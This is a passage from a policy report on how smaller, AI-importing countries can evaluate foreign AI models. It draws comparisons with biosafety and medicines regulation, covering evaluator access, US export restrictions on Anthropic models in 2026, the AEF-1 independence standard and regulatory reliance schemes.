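A card often leaves out what matters to the importing country. Only four of the 23 model releases discussed earlier reported any multilingual safety tests. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) mapped evaluations by developers and outsiders, and found people from the Global South underrepresented as both evaluators and subjects. Outsiders also rarely see the contracts under which a company lets someone test its models. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, so a result may be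 missing because the company disliked it.

Many governments outside the two leading AI powers accept the developer's own account. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and recorded self-assessment in 90 of them. Thirty allowed assessment by an independent third party, in some cases as an alternative to self-assessment. In these jurisdictions, rules that require an outside assessor tend to come from financial supervision or data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, requires licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. This is a sensible precaution, but it does little to establish whether the model gives dangerous answers.

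### How evaluators get access before release

Testing before release begins when the developer gives an evaluator a snapshot of the unfinished model, usually for a limited time. One evaluator, SecureBio, asks for a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and settings. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do for someone who got past them. SecureBio then shows its draft report to the developer, who may point out confidential business information but is not allowed to remove bad results.

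Evaluators need the developer's practical help as well as the snapshot. OpenAI points out that older tests treated models as chatbots that answer one question at a time, while current models use tools and keep track of work over many steps. The people who know how to set up those tools properly usually work for the developer.

In Britain, access of this kind is voluntary. Rost calls the labs' voluntary commitments the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems. They give the AI Security Institute a chance to find problems while the company can still fix them, which is an advantage over testing afterwards. But an evaluator that depends on a developer's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they want future work from the developer or grow close to its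 staff.

The American arrangement is formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit their models for government testing for 30 days before general release, and disclaimed any intention to create a licensing requirement. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was launching GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners", at the government's request. It launched the model broadly in July, after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company would feel free to refuse after what happened to Anthropic, another American frontier lab, on 12 June. The think tank politically opposes the administration, but OpenAI's announcement supports its account of the delay.

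Other countries can't see the US rules for testing AI models. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

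Even Britain, which has the best-funded institute of its kind, could not count on access to new models. In September the White House wanted an American review before the British institute tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The reason given was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). By 11 October the administration had dropped its request that developers withhold unreleased models from Britain, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's staff, budget, skill and relationship with the companies had not changed between September and October.

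Institutes elsewhere generally test models that are already on sale or free to download. None of the 12 African projects in the previous section documents access to a model before its release, so they produced their evidence after the developer had decided to launch. The models that governments named in their first two joint tests were already public, with downloadable weights.

Early access would help a small institute less than one might expect. If a four-person team had the same 30 days as the US government, it would have about 640 working hours. Scoring a thousand answers in Swahili takes about 33 hours, so the team could finish a good language test and tell the developer what to fix. But timing skilled people on very long tasks, as METR does, could take the 8,100 hours calculated earlier. Even with full access, the team would run out of time to test for dangerous abilities.

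### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable in June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It released the model only to selected companies and agencies, so they could repair their systems first. Two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, followed. The table lists what happened next, as reconstructed mainly from Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

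| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation | The EU expected to be able to examine it |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The EU lost its access within days of the offer |
| 13 June | Anthropic suspended both models for everyone | Nobody could use either |
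| 26 June | The government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 | Foreign institutes remained shut out |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions | Anthropic could admit foreign partners again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned to the public | Anyone could test Fable 5; Anthropic was still arranging wider access to Mythos 5 |

The order covered foreign nationals, including those who worked for American companies. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The order also affected Anthropic's own staff. According to Tech Policy Press, the commerce secretary's letter easing the order on 26 June said that the company's foreign employees no longer needed a licence.

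The legal publication Lawfare describes this as the first time a government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Earlier American controls on AI had applied almost entirely to chips. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but unsettled, partly because it is unclear whether the rules cover someone who only sends questions to a model over the internet. He also finds no coherent standard for when the government may use this power, so it is very hard for a foreign institute to predict the next order.

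The government may have had good reasons for the restrictions, since a model that finds software weaknesses quickly is useful to attackers. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. They lasted less than three weeks, but nobody planning a test in mid-June could have known they would end so soon.

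Suppose a Kenyan institute had been a few days into a Swahili test of Fable 5 when access stopped. It could still have published the answers it had saved, but it could not have repeated a doubtful question or tried a second wording. When the model came back, the institute would have had to check whether the company had changed anything. By the definition used here, its evaluation would have stopped being independent on 13 June, because the institute could no longer run or repeat the tests.

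For an evaluator, losing a model completely is less dangerous than being unable to examine one that others can use. Between 13 and 26 June no Kenyan clinic could use Fable 5, so patients were not relying on a model the institute couldn't check, though the loss would have disrupted any clinic that had built its records system on it. The days after 26 June were worse in principle, because American organisations could use Mythos 5 while foreign institutes could not examine it. A hacking model can harm a country whose citizens aren't allowed to use it, and that country's government would have to judge the threat from American reports. The immediate risk was probably small, since the users were few and vetted, but the same arrangement would matter more if a model leaked or a criminal group obtained something similar.

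The EU's experience is the most instructive for smaller countries. The EU had a large market, had negotiated for weeks and was dealing with a company willing to grant access, but it lost that access because of a US government order that was not addressed to it. A contract with Anthropic could not have prevented this, because the US government can forbid a company from providing access it has promised. A foreign evaluator of an American online model therefore needs permission from both the developer and the US government, but can negotiate only with the developer. Leaders at the G7 summit in June also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which would help only the countries on the list.

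The US government has a commercial reason to use this power sparingly. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said that foreign customers will hesitate to commit to American AI if they think the US government could switch it off. That concern may restrain the government over ordinary products it wants to sell abroad, but it is less reassuring for the most dangerous models, which evaluators most need to see. In practice, such an order would not affect weights that an institute has already downloaded, whichever country they came from, though the open models discussed earlier tended to do worse in African languages.

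### AEF-1 and a small institute

In December 2025, eight organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum set a standard, AEF-1, with minimum conditions for an outside evaluation to count as independent. The forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research institute RAND, and the EU's AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

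AEF-1 requires that the evaluator can at least ask the model open-ended questions and, ideally, see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how the findings are presented. The table shows how SecureBio, which helped write the standard, applies its main headings, and how a four-person public institute would fare if it tested a clinic's chatbot through a customer account.

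| Condition | SecureBio's practice | Small institute testing a clinic's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Enough access and resources | Asks for near-final versions and for versions without safeguards | Meets it, because the product on sale is what the clinic will use |
| Few conflicts of interest | Discloses its funding and accepts none that depends on the result | Meets it if the institute pays for its own use |
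| Control over the analysis | Chooses the methods and writes its own public report | Meets it unless the customer terms restrict testing or publication |
| Open methods and results | Reports the settings, the versions and the dates of access | Partly meets it, since the company may not reveal which version answered |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and real trade secrets | Meets it by protecting patients' data and its own unpublished questions |

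Evaluators should read the customer terms carefully. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Some researchers therefore want a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that a contract between evaluator and developer cover this protection, access, security and conflicts of interest. It also recommends a procedure for requesting more access later, because evaluators cannot foresee everything they will need. A small institute could ask for all of this when its government is about to buy a product, but at other times it has little to offer in return.

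If the same institute wanted to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, it would fail the first condition. It would need a version of the model without safeguards, specialists to judge the answers and a secure place to store them. A developer has good reason to refuse to give that version to a team with no record in the field.

Adan and colleagues applied AEF-1 to the eight evaluations in their sample that had an African evaluator, and none documented all the conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would, so this is weak evidence of a specifically African problem. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest, and they were limited by money rather than by a provider's terms. Adan and colleagues also object that organisations with plenty of computing power and access wrote most of AEF-1. This objection is fair for the requirements on resources, but the disclosure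 rules take little effort to follow. SecureBio states in its public report when it thinks its access was insufficient, and an institute with four staff can do the same in two sentences.

### How much assurance an audit gives

AEF-1 covers the conditions of a single evaluation. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed a month later describe how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them. They also examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, whereas auditors at lower levels can draw conclusions mainly about one system.

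AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

An institute with only a customer account probably doesn't reach AAL-1, since the scheme assumes access to non-public information. But the levels measure confidence in a developer's claims about safety and security, and a ministry's decision may depend on something else. A count of dangerous errors in Tigrinya would barely affect the assurance level, but it could still decide whether the ministry buys a translation tool. An audit at the highest level might establish that the company was honest about everything it had measured, yet omit Tigrinya because the company had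 never measured the model's performance in it.

A public institute has one advantage over many private auditors. Brundage and colleagues worry about auditors who are paid by the companies they audit, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. They also want to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An institute avoids both problems if it is funded from the national budget and chooses what to assess.

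A government that relies on someone else's audit should check which version it has and when it was written. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and sometimes regulators receive the full report, while others might see a summary or a redacted text. They probably had the developer's own regulators in mind, so a small importing country could easily end up with the summary. The date matters because updates to the model or its surrounding software can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. For this reason, they want every finding to state the conditions under which it stays valid.

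Conrad Stosz of Transluce and Charles Foster of METR helped write both AEF-1 and the assurance levels, so the two are not independent opinions. Several organisations behind them evaluate models professionally and would benefit from more demand for such work, but they also have more practical experience of what companies withhold than almost anyone else.

### The biosafety regulator's position

An official reviewing a dossier on modified maize can make the company answer questions, because it needs the official's permission to sell the seed for planting. An official reviewing an AI model's system card has less legal power, because there is usually nothing to approve. The model may already be in use, and the developer loses little by ignoring a letter from a small country.

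An AI model is often easier to test than a genetically modified crop. Testing a crop can take land, whole seasons and the company's permission, while anyone with a customer account can question a new chatbot on the day it goes on sale. But a biosafety official can freeze a sample of maize seed and test it again in five years, and the company cannot alter that sample. An AI evaluator who relies on an online service has no sample to keep. Saved answers show how the model behaved when it was tested, but the developer may have changed it since.

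### Why developers limit access

Developers have serious reasons for limiting access, the strongest of which is security. If an evaluator holds a copy of a model's weights, or can use the model with its safeguards off, a thief can attack the evaluator instead of the company. The risk grows with the number of evaluators. If each has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is just under 10% with ten evaluators and 63% with a hundred. It would be higher still if some were small institutes with poor security. For this reason, RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, treats access and security as risks to manage together.

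Testing can also create a risk of misuse. If a model can help make a pathogen, a test of that ability produces dangerous text, and SecureBio withholds such material. Companies have trade secrets to protect too, since an evaluator who learns how a model was trained may later join a competitor. Helping evaluators also takes time. If 190 governments each wanted two days of an engineer's help with every new model, each model would require 380 working days.

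The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, accepts that third-party assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims and add independence and expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the company to decide when they are appropriate. A company could use that phrase to turn away an incompetent evaluator or an inconvenient one, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

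Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries solved much of the problem of protecting secrets during audits long ago. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to test their systems. An AI developer can let a few auditors read sensitive files on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or use an AI system to summarise material too sensitive to share. Waiting periods before staff move between auditors and companies would reduce the risk to trade secrets. These measures suit a well-funded auditor who can travel to California better than they suit an institute in Lusaka, but they show that a company has options between handing over the weights and refusing access.

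Keeping foreign institutes out also harms everyone else's security. Chatham House argues that it weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a global crisis that AI helped to cause, such as a financial crash. It also argues that restrictions will not fully stop valuable technology from spreading. This second point is less persuasive, because a restriction that delays the spread of a hacking tool by six months gives defenders six months to repair their software. Anthropic's limited release in April was meant to give defenders that kind of time.

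Developers therefore have good reason to restrict access to weights and to versions without safeguards, at least when a model has serious hacking or biological abilities. That reason does not apply to most of what a small institute would ask for: a stable version of a product already on sale, a warning before that version changes, and permission to publish. None of these would help anyone steal a model, so a developer that refuses them is protecting itself from embarrassment or saving a little money.

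## Where does the comparison with biosafety fail?

The comparison fails mainly on enforcement and on how long a test result stays valid. Customs officers can hold a shipment of seed, which stays the same after approval, but they can't hold a chatbot that runs on a foreign server and can change after approval. Testing is easier for AI evaluators than for biosafety assessors. The comparison works best for the receiving environment, because the risks of both crops and models depend on where people use them.

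### An unusual precedent

Few authors have compared AI governance with the Cartagena Protocol. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), AI scholars draw on examples such as the bodies that oversee civil aviation, those that assess climate science, the physics laboratory CERN and arms control treaties. Scholars who draw on biology have usually chosen examples other than the Protocol. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examines the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a class of weapons. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with genetic engineering, but looks at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for their own experiments, and the later dispute over editing human embryos. *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* (Powles) draws lessons from a national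 regulator. The campaign organisation ETC Group connects AI with the Protocol, but focuses on organisms that people design using AI.

Most of this work asks how the world, or one rich country, should control a dangerous technology. An importer instead has to find out enough about a product that someone else made. Few people have made the comparison with biosafety, so it has had little criticism. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, give a good reason to be careful with it. They complain that proposals for new AI institutions often rest on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies", which can lead governments to copy institutions that don't fit.

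### Easier to test

AI tests are quick to share as well as to run. Once a team in northern Ethiopia has written 500 medical questions in Tigrinya, a team in Eritrea can run them the same afternoon, and either can check the other's results. But copied tests have the same drawback as copied biosafety templates, because a country that reuses its neighbour's questions without editing them will learn how the model handles the neighbour's medicines and clinics rather than its own.

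Open weights make the evaluator's task easier still. American maize scientists needed the seed companies' permission to study patented seed, but anyone can examine a downloaded model. An evaluator can also keep an exact copy indefinitely. It can use a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, to check whether the model on a hospital's server is the one it tested. A biosafety laboratory needs a reference sample to identify a modified seed, and often has to get it from the company.

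AI evaluators also have plenty of models to practise on, whereas most of the Parties counted in 2020 had received no recent application to release a modified organism. Trainees could start with an old model whose faults are already published and see how many they find. This would give them practice in testing, but not in persuading a minister to act on the result. In Burkina Faso, the industry planted the cotton even though scientists had measured its fibres correctly.

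Mistakes are also easier to reverse when the product is an online service. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within a day of the US order in June 2026, whereas nobody can recall a gene that has spread to a wild plant. A government can therefore reasonably try a low-risk online tool with less evidence than it would want for a crop, provided it monitors the results.

Downloaded weights are more like seed in this respect, and probably worse, because copying them costs almost nothing. Under Article 25 of the Protocol, a country that receives an illegal shipment of modified organisms can ask the country of origin to pay for returning or destroying it. Nobody could take back or destroy every copy of a file that thousands of people have.

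### Harder to keep track of

The Bt maize that South African farmers planted in 1998 was still making the same toxin in 2013, but by then the borers that eat it had adapted. Criminals likewise adapt to an online AI model's safeguards, but the developer can change the model itself. Biosafety also needs monitoring. In submissions summarised by the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), contributors wanted it to catch harms that the risk assessment had missed and to show whether the assessment's conclusions were sound. For an online model, monitoring is a much larger share of the work.

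Suppose a ministry repeats its tests every 90 days, and the developer releases a harmful update at a random time between tests. On average, the next test will come 45 days later. Even if that test catches the problem immediately, a service with a million uses a year will have handled about 123,000 requests by then. Weekly tests would cut this to about 9,600. Models that change are therefore harder to assess, but cheap repeat tests offset much of the difficulty.

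The Protocol also asks governments to try to ensure that an organism is observed for a period suited to its life cycle before use. This is awkward to apply to AI. If a developer replaces a model after six months, three months of observation will use up half the time it is on sale.

Border checks are of little use for online services. Article 18 of the Cartagena Protocol requires documents to accompany modified organisms. For seed, these identify the organism and its relevant traits. For commodities, they state that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms. A hospital records system with an AI model inside arrives with no such documents, so an evaluator may not know there is a model to test.

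The history of encryption suggests that governments can do little to stop software crossing the border, though refusing to buy a product still works as well for software as for seed. The United States classed encryption products as munitions and restricted their export for about two decades. According to Vermeer, the restrictions probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users abroad got it anyway. The restrictions also led engineers to build a weak "export-grade" option into technical standards. This practice was linked to security flaws that came to light as late as 2023, in a radio standard used by public safety organisations. An AI developer could likewise offer foreigners a different version of its model, so evaluators should test the version their own country receives.

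A model's behaviour also depends on the product around it, including its instructions, its filters and the data it can look up. Biosafety has a similar problem, because the fibre of Burkina Faso's Bt cotton depended on the variety that carried the genes. But breeders take years to move a gene into a new variety, while a software company can put a model into a new product in days. If ten models each go into 20 products, evaluators already have 200 combinations to test, and every update adds more. The only practical answer is to test the few finished products that could do the most damage.

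### No duty to notify

No treaty requires an AI developer, or its government, to notify an importing country or send it any data. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists many international initiatives, including OECD principles, a UNESCO recommendation and a G7 code of conduct, but these are voluntary. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but Javadi points out in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* that it exempts national security and gives private companies a way to avoid its obligations. Villalobos and Maas add that it makes exceptions for activities before deployment, which is when an importer would most want the developer's data. Under Article 16(4), quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each government must consider whether certain uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium, but it has to find the evidence itself.

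AI has no equivalent of the Cartagena Protocol, which makes assessment harder, but perhaps by less than one would expect. The United States, the largest exporter of modified crops, never joined the protocol and so had no treaty duty to notify importing countries. Those countries could still demand a dossier under their own laws, because a company that wanted to sell seed for planting needed their approval. They could pass similar laws for AI now. The bigger obstacle is that a developer may not care much about losing a small market, while that country's citizens would lose the service if the developer withdrew. A treaty would help mainly by letting many small countries make the same demand at once.

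The concentration of suppliers weakens importers further. Importers of modified crops also dealt with a few large companies, but the group of exporting countries in the Protocol's negotiations had six members. Most leading AI models come from two countries, so an order from one government can remove a large part of the supply. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* (2026) describes AI entering public services "under conditions of dependency", with few actors controlling data, computing and model design. Concentration does help with testing, because if ministries in five countries use the same model, one good Swahili test is useful to all of them.

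### The receiving environment of an AI model

Under Annex III of the Protocol, assessors should consider the "likely potential receiving environment" of a modified organism, including its location, climate, ecology and biological diversity. An AI model also has a receiving environment, which local people usually know better than the developer does.

| Part of the environment | What an assessor would record | Why the risk differs between countries |
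|---|---|---|
| Languages | What people really type and say, including mixed languages | The model makes more errors in some languages than in others |
| Institutions | Who acts on the answers, and under which laws | A wrong deadline does more harm where courts refuse late appeals |
| Users | Age, reading ability and experience with AI | A patient may miss an error that a nurse would notice |
| Existing safeguards | The checks that already catch mistakes | A pharmacist may question an impossible dose |
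| Exposed systems | Old software and weak payment systems | A hacking model does more damage where hospitals rarely update their software |

A simple formula shows how much these things can matter. If people use a tool *N* times, it makes a dangerous error with probability *p*, and local staff catch a share *c* of those errors, the expected number that get through is:

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose two hospitals each use the same AI model 10,000 times, and it makes dangerous errors 2% of the time, or 200 at each hospital. At the first, pharmacists catch 95% of the errors and miss ten. The second has no pharmacist, and its staff catch 20% and miss 160. The second hospital has 16 times as many uncaught errors from the same model.

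Testing the model alone cannot establish *c*, the share of its errors that staff notice. A ministry could measure *c* by adding 100 known errors to practice cases and counting how many the staff catch. If the developer has said that human review will make the tool safe, the result could disprove that claim.

The ministry would need to repeat the exercise, because people check less carefully once they trust a tool. South African farmers stopped inspecting their Bt maize for the same reason. If the first hospital caught 80% of errors instead of 95%, the number it missed would rise from 10 to 40, even though the model hadn't changed.

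Under Annex III, assessors also compare a modified organism with its unmodified parent. For AI, the natural comparison is with whatever people do now. If patients' relatives currently interpret for the nurse and make dangerous mistakes in 6% of instructions, a translation tool that does so in 2% would be an improvement. AI evaluations that report only the tool's failure rate omit this comparison. As with the South African insects, someone has to measure the starting point before the new product arrives.

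The comparison fails for harm that comes from abroad. Annex III of the Protocol covers the risks an organism poses in the environment that receives it, but a criminal in one country can use an AI model to hack a hospital in another country where nobody has access to the model. The second country can still find out which of its hospitals run old software, which would help it decide what to repair. Banning the model at home would not protect the hospital.

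### Disputed harms and trade politics

Some people will object that the Protocol is a poor precedent because its members never agreed on how dangerous modified organisms were, and because its politics were really about trade. *Regulating biotech trade* (Falkner, 2000) supports the second point. The talks first focused on developing countries' lack of regulatory capacity, but turned into a conflict among rich countries as the area planted with modified crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999. Exporters won an exemption from advance consent for commodities, which made up the vast majority of the trade. Negotiators also could not agree on whether the Protocol or existing trade rules should prevail, so they wrote in the preamble both that the Protocol changed no existing rights and that it was not subordinate to other agreements.

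*International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review by employees of the chemical company BASF, supports the view that existing regulation has dealt adequately with the risks. It criticises the treaty bodies for focusing almost exclusively on precaution. BASF has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Tsioumani describes the debate over benefits and risks as still polarised. But if the review is right, weak risk assessment did little harm to safety in importing countries, and excessive caution may have kept useful crops from farmers.

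The lessons about assessment mostly hold despite this objection. Scientists could measure resistance in stem borers and the length of cotton fibres whatever they thought of genetic engineering. A government needs its own evidence more when exporters and campaigners disagree about a product. AI is disputed too. Vermeer notes that early genetic engineers broadly agreed on the meaningful risks of their work, and that AI researchers have no similar consensus.

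AI also has its own trade politics, as the American export order showed, so the Protocol's history may be a fair guide to what a treaty on AI imports would look like. According to Falkner, the principle of advance consent was uncontroversial, and disputes began over how much of the trade it would cover. Governments might similarly agree on advance notice for a narrow class of AI systems and exempt the general chatbots that most people use.

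The objection is stronger against precaution. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes a weak form of the precautionary principle, which justifies restrictions under uncertainty without requiring them. That seems about right for AI, since a ministry should be able to keep an untested tool out of its clinics without first proving harm. But refusal can also harm patients, who may go without any interpreter. Powles argues from Australia's experience that regulating a technology until it has a record of safe use does not stop innovation. Australia's regulator also continually identifies low-risk work that needs less scrutiny, which takes expertise that a small importing country may not have.

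### Medicines and aviation as alternatives

Medicines regulation is the most popular alternative precedent. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares today's AI to the era of snake oil, before the United States had a strong medicines regulator. Such a regulator can demand trials for a stated use and keep a product off the market. This approach suits an AI tool that reads X-rays better than it suits a general chatbot, which has no single stated use. It also requires a large staff and a market that companies are unwilling to lose. Many smaller medicines regulators depend on cooperation with others.

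Aviation is a weaker precedent than biosafety for an importer. An airliner works much the same in Nairobi as in Seattle, so a safety certificate from the country that built it remains useful abroad. Crashes are also hard to hide. But a chatbot that passes its tests in English can fail in Twi, and the people it misleads may never find out. Biosafety assessors start by asking what is different about the place where people will use the product. Medicines regulation is still the better model for the power to demand evidence and to monitor a product after approval.

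## When can a country rely on assessments made elsewhere?

A country can safely rely on a test result from elsewhere if everything the result depends on is the same in both places. A modified soybean contains the same protein in Hanoi as in Ottawa, and an AI model that can break into a server in Manchester can break into the same kind of server in Nairobi. But a model that is safe in English may not be safe in Amharic. The country also needs to see how the other authority got its result, and to have staff who would notice if the result didn't apply locally. The experience of food and medicines regulators, who have shared their work for years, suggests that small groups of countries can do this well but slowly.

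### Recognition, reliance and joint assessment

Governments use other countries' work in three main ways, which differ in how much they leave for their own staff to do.

| Arrangement | What the country does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Accepts another authority's decision | A law that allows it, similar conditions of use, and confidence in the other authority |
| Reliance | Uses another authority's assessment, then makes its own decision | The full report, proof that the product is the same, and staff who can spot gaps |
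| Joint assessment | Does part of the work and reviews the rest, then makes its own decision | The same application at the same time, compatible methods and deadlines, and permission to share confidential data |

The terms vary between fields. The OECD (2023), in its guidance on modified foods, uses "recognition" to mean that an agency accepts another agency's conclusions about safety but still makes the final decision itself. Under the definitions in the table, that is a strong form of reliance.

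The OECD guidance describes how regulators can build trust in steps. They begin by reviewing each other's past assessments, then assess the same application in parallel, and later share or divide the work. Accepting a conclusion without reviewing it is the most advanced step. A country with few assessors is tempted to start with that step because it lacks the staff for the earlier ones, but without them it has little basis for judging whose conclusions to accept.

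WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends reliance as a general principle. National regulators can then concentrate on work that nobody abroad can do for them, such as watching for side effects and overseeing local factories and distributors. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) also presents reliance as a response to scarce resources and increasingly complex products.

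Drug companies also like reliance because it gets their products to market sooner. IFPMA's *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization* (2025), a position paper from their international association, argues that reliance strengthens a regulator's decisions and leaves its authority intact. That is formally true, but in practice it depends on whether the regulator could ever reach a different decision from the one it relied on. A regulator that has never done so in hundreds of cases may just be copying other regulators' decisions.

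### Vietnam's five-country rule

Vietnam has a rule that comes close to recognition. LawNet's *What are the conditions for genetically modified organisms* describes two ways a modified organism could qualify as food under a 2010 decree. Either a Vietnamese council appraised the dossier and found no uncontrollable risk to health, or at least five developed countries had already permitted the organism as food and seen no risk.

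A new decree took effect in Vietnam in January 2026. According to USDA, the US agriculture department, it cut the time limit for products with five foreign approvals from OECD or G20 members from 90 working days to 45, or about nine weeks. Other products now have a limit of 90 working days. FAO's *Viet Nam*, a country profile, describes an earlier procedure in which a committee had 180 days to review the dossier and the ministry had another 30 to decide. The committee did a desk review, reading the company's evidence without running its own tests.

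By 2020, Vietnam had issued 45 certificates for modified maize, soybeans, canola, sugar beet, alfalfa and cotton, according to ISAAA's *Biotech Maize Area in Vietnam Expands to 92,000 Hectares* (2020). Eight of these covered animal feed only. Vietnam imports a lot of soy and maize, so it benefits from faster approval. But the number of certificates is weak evidence about whether Vietnamese reviewers became more skilled, because it does not show how many products used the five-country route or whether the reviewers ever disagreed with a foreign regulator. They will probably get less practice from now on, because gene-edited organisms without foreign DNA no longer face the strict rules for modified ones, according to ISAAA's *Vietnam Updates Regulatory Framework for Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

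Five approvals also provide less reassurance if the regulators all read the same dossier. Suppose that only half of all serious faults are visible in the dossier, and that each regulator catches 70% of those. One regulator would miss 65% of all faults. Five regulators working separately would catch nearly all the visible faults but none of the others, so they would still miss just over 50%. A sixth country would therefore learn more from one new test than from five more approvals.

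The rule is most defensible for food, since people digest a protein in much the same way everywhere, although a country where people eat maize three times a day should check whether the foreign assessors assumed smaller portions. It would be much riskier for planting, as South Africa's stem borers showed. Vietnam's 2010 decree treats food and planting as separate decisions, with a biosafety certificate as well as the certificates for food and feed (Official Gazette, 2010).

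### Shared assessments in Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Canada's health department and Food Standards Australia New Zealand share the work of assessing genetically modified foods. One agency writes the assessment, the other reviews it, and each makes its own decision.

The two agencies took nearly two decades to reach a full pilot. They signed an agreement on exchanging information in 2001 and began studying closer cooperation in 2013. They compared their old assessments, then assessed a maize in parallel in 2015 and a vitamin-enriched rice in 2017. For the first full pilot, in 2020–21, they chose a herbicide-tolerant canola, a familiar kind of product, so that they could concentrate on the procedure.

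| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Canola MON94100 | Maize DP-51291-2 |
| Lead assessor | Canada | Australia and New Zealand |
| Approvals | Both in April 2021 | February 2024 (Australia and New Zealand) and July 2024 (Canada) |
| Main difficulty | The agencies used different report formats | Applicants needed clearer instructions |

According to the OECD, the first pilot cut about five months from the Australasian agency's process, which normally takes about nine. The second pilot also saved the Canadians time, but the two approvals came five months apart. Sharing an assessment does not remove other national requirements. Canada, for example, will not approve a modified plant for food until it has finished any required assessments for animal feed and planting.

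The agencies now offer the process to any company that meets their conditions, which FSANZ (the Australasian agency) lists. The company must send identical information to both agencies, seek approval from both at about the same time, and let them share its confidential data. The first assessment takes two to four months, and the other agency's review takes three to four weeks.

The agencies probably kept their skills under this arrangement, because they take turns to lead and the reviewing agency can ask for changes. They also had to explain their differences to each other. For instance, Canada looks at a plant's natural allergens, while Australia and New Zealand look at herbicide residues. But both agencies were experienced before they started, so the pilots do not show that sharing can make an inexperienced agency competent.

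### African medicines regulators

Southern Africa's medicines regulators are a closer match for countries with few specialists. In 2013, the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to review medicines together under the name ZAZIBONA, and other countries in the region joined later. A company sends the same dossier to each country where it wants to sell its medicine. One regulator writes the first review and another checks it. Assessors from all the participating countries then meet to agree on a recommendation, but each country makes its own decision.

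This arrangement offers regular practice on real applications alongside more experienced colleagues, which the biosafety workshops mostly lacked. It should therefore build skill, but proving that would require comparing the assessors' reviews from before and after they joined. Its weak point is that each country must still register a medicine after the joint recommendation, so patients in a country with a slow registration office may wait long after their neighbours have the drug.

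The WHO runs a reliance scheme for diagnostic tests, in which national regulators use an existing assessment but make their own decisions. By late 2025, 41 national authorities had joined the scheme and 38 products had gone through it, in an average of 71 days. That is quick, but 38 products is few for 41 authorities, and some have presumably signed the agreement without using it much.

The African Medicines Agency is more ambitious, though it supports and coordinates national regulators rather than replacing them. The African Union adopted its treaty in 2019, the treaty came into force in 2021, and the agency appointed its first director-general in 2025. Its record is too short to judge, but it took six years to get from a treaty to a director. If governments adopted a treaty for an African AI agency in 2026, the same pace would mean a first director in 2032.

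### Why regional biosafety cooperation mostly failed

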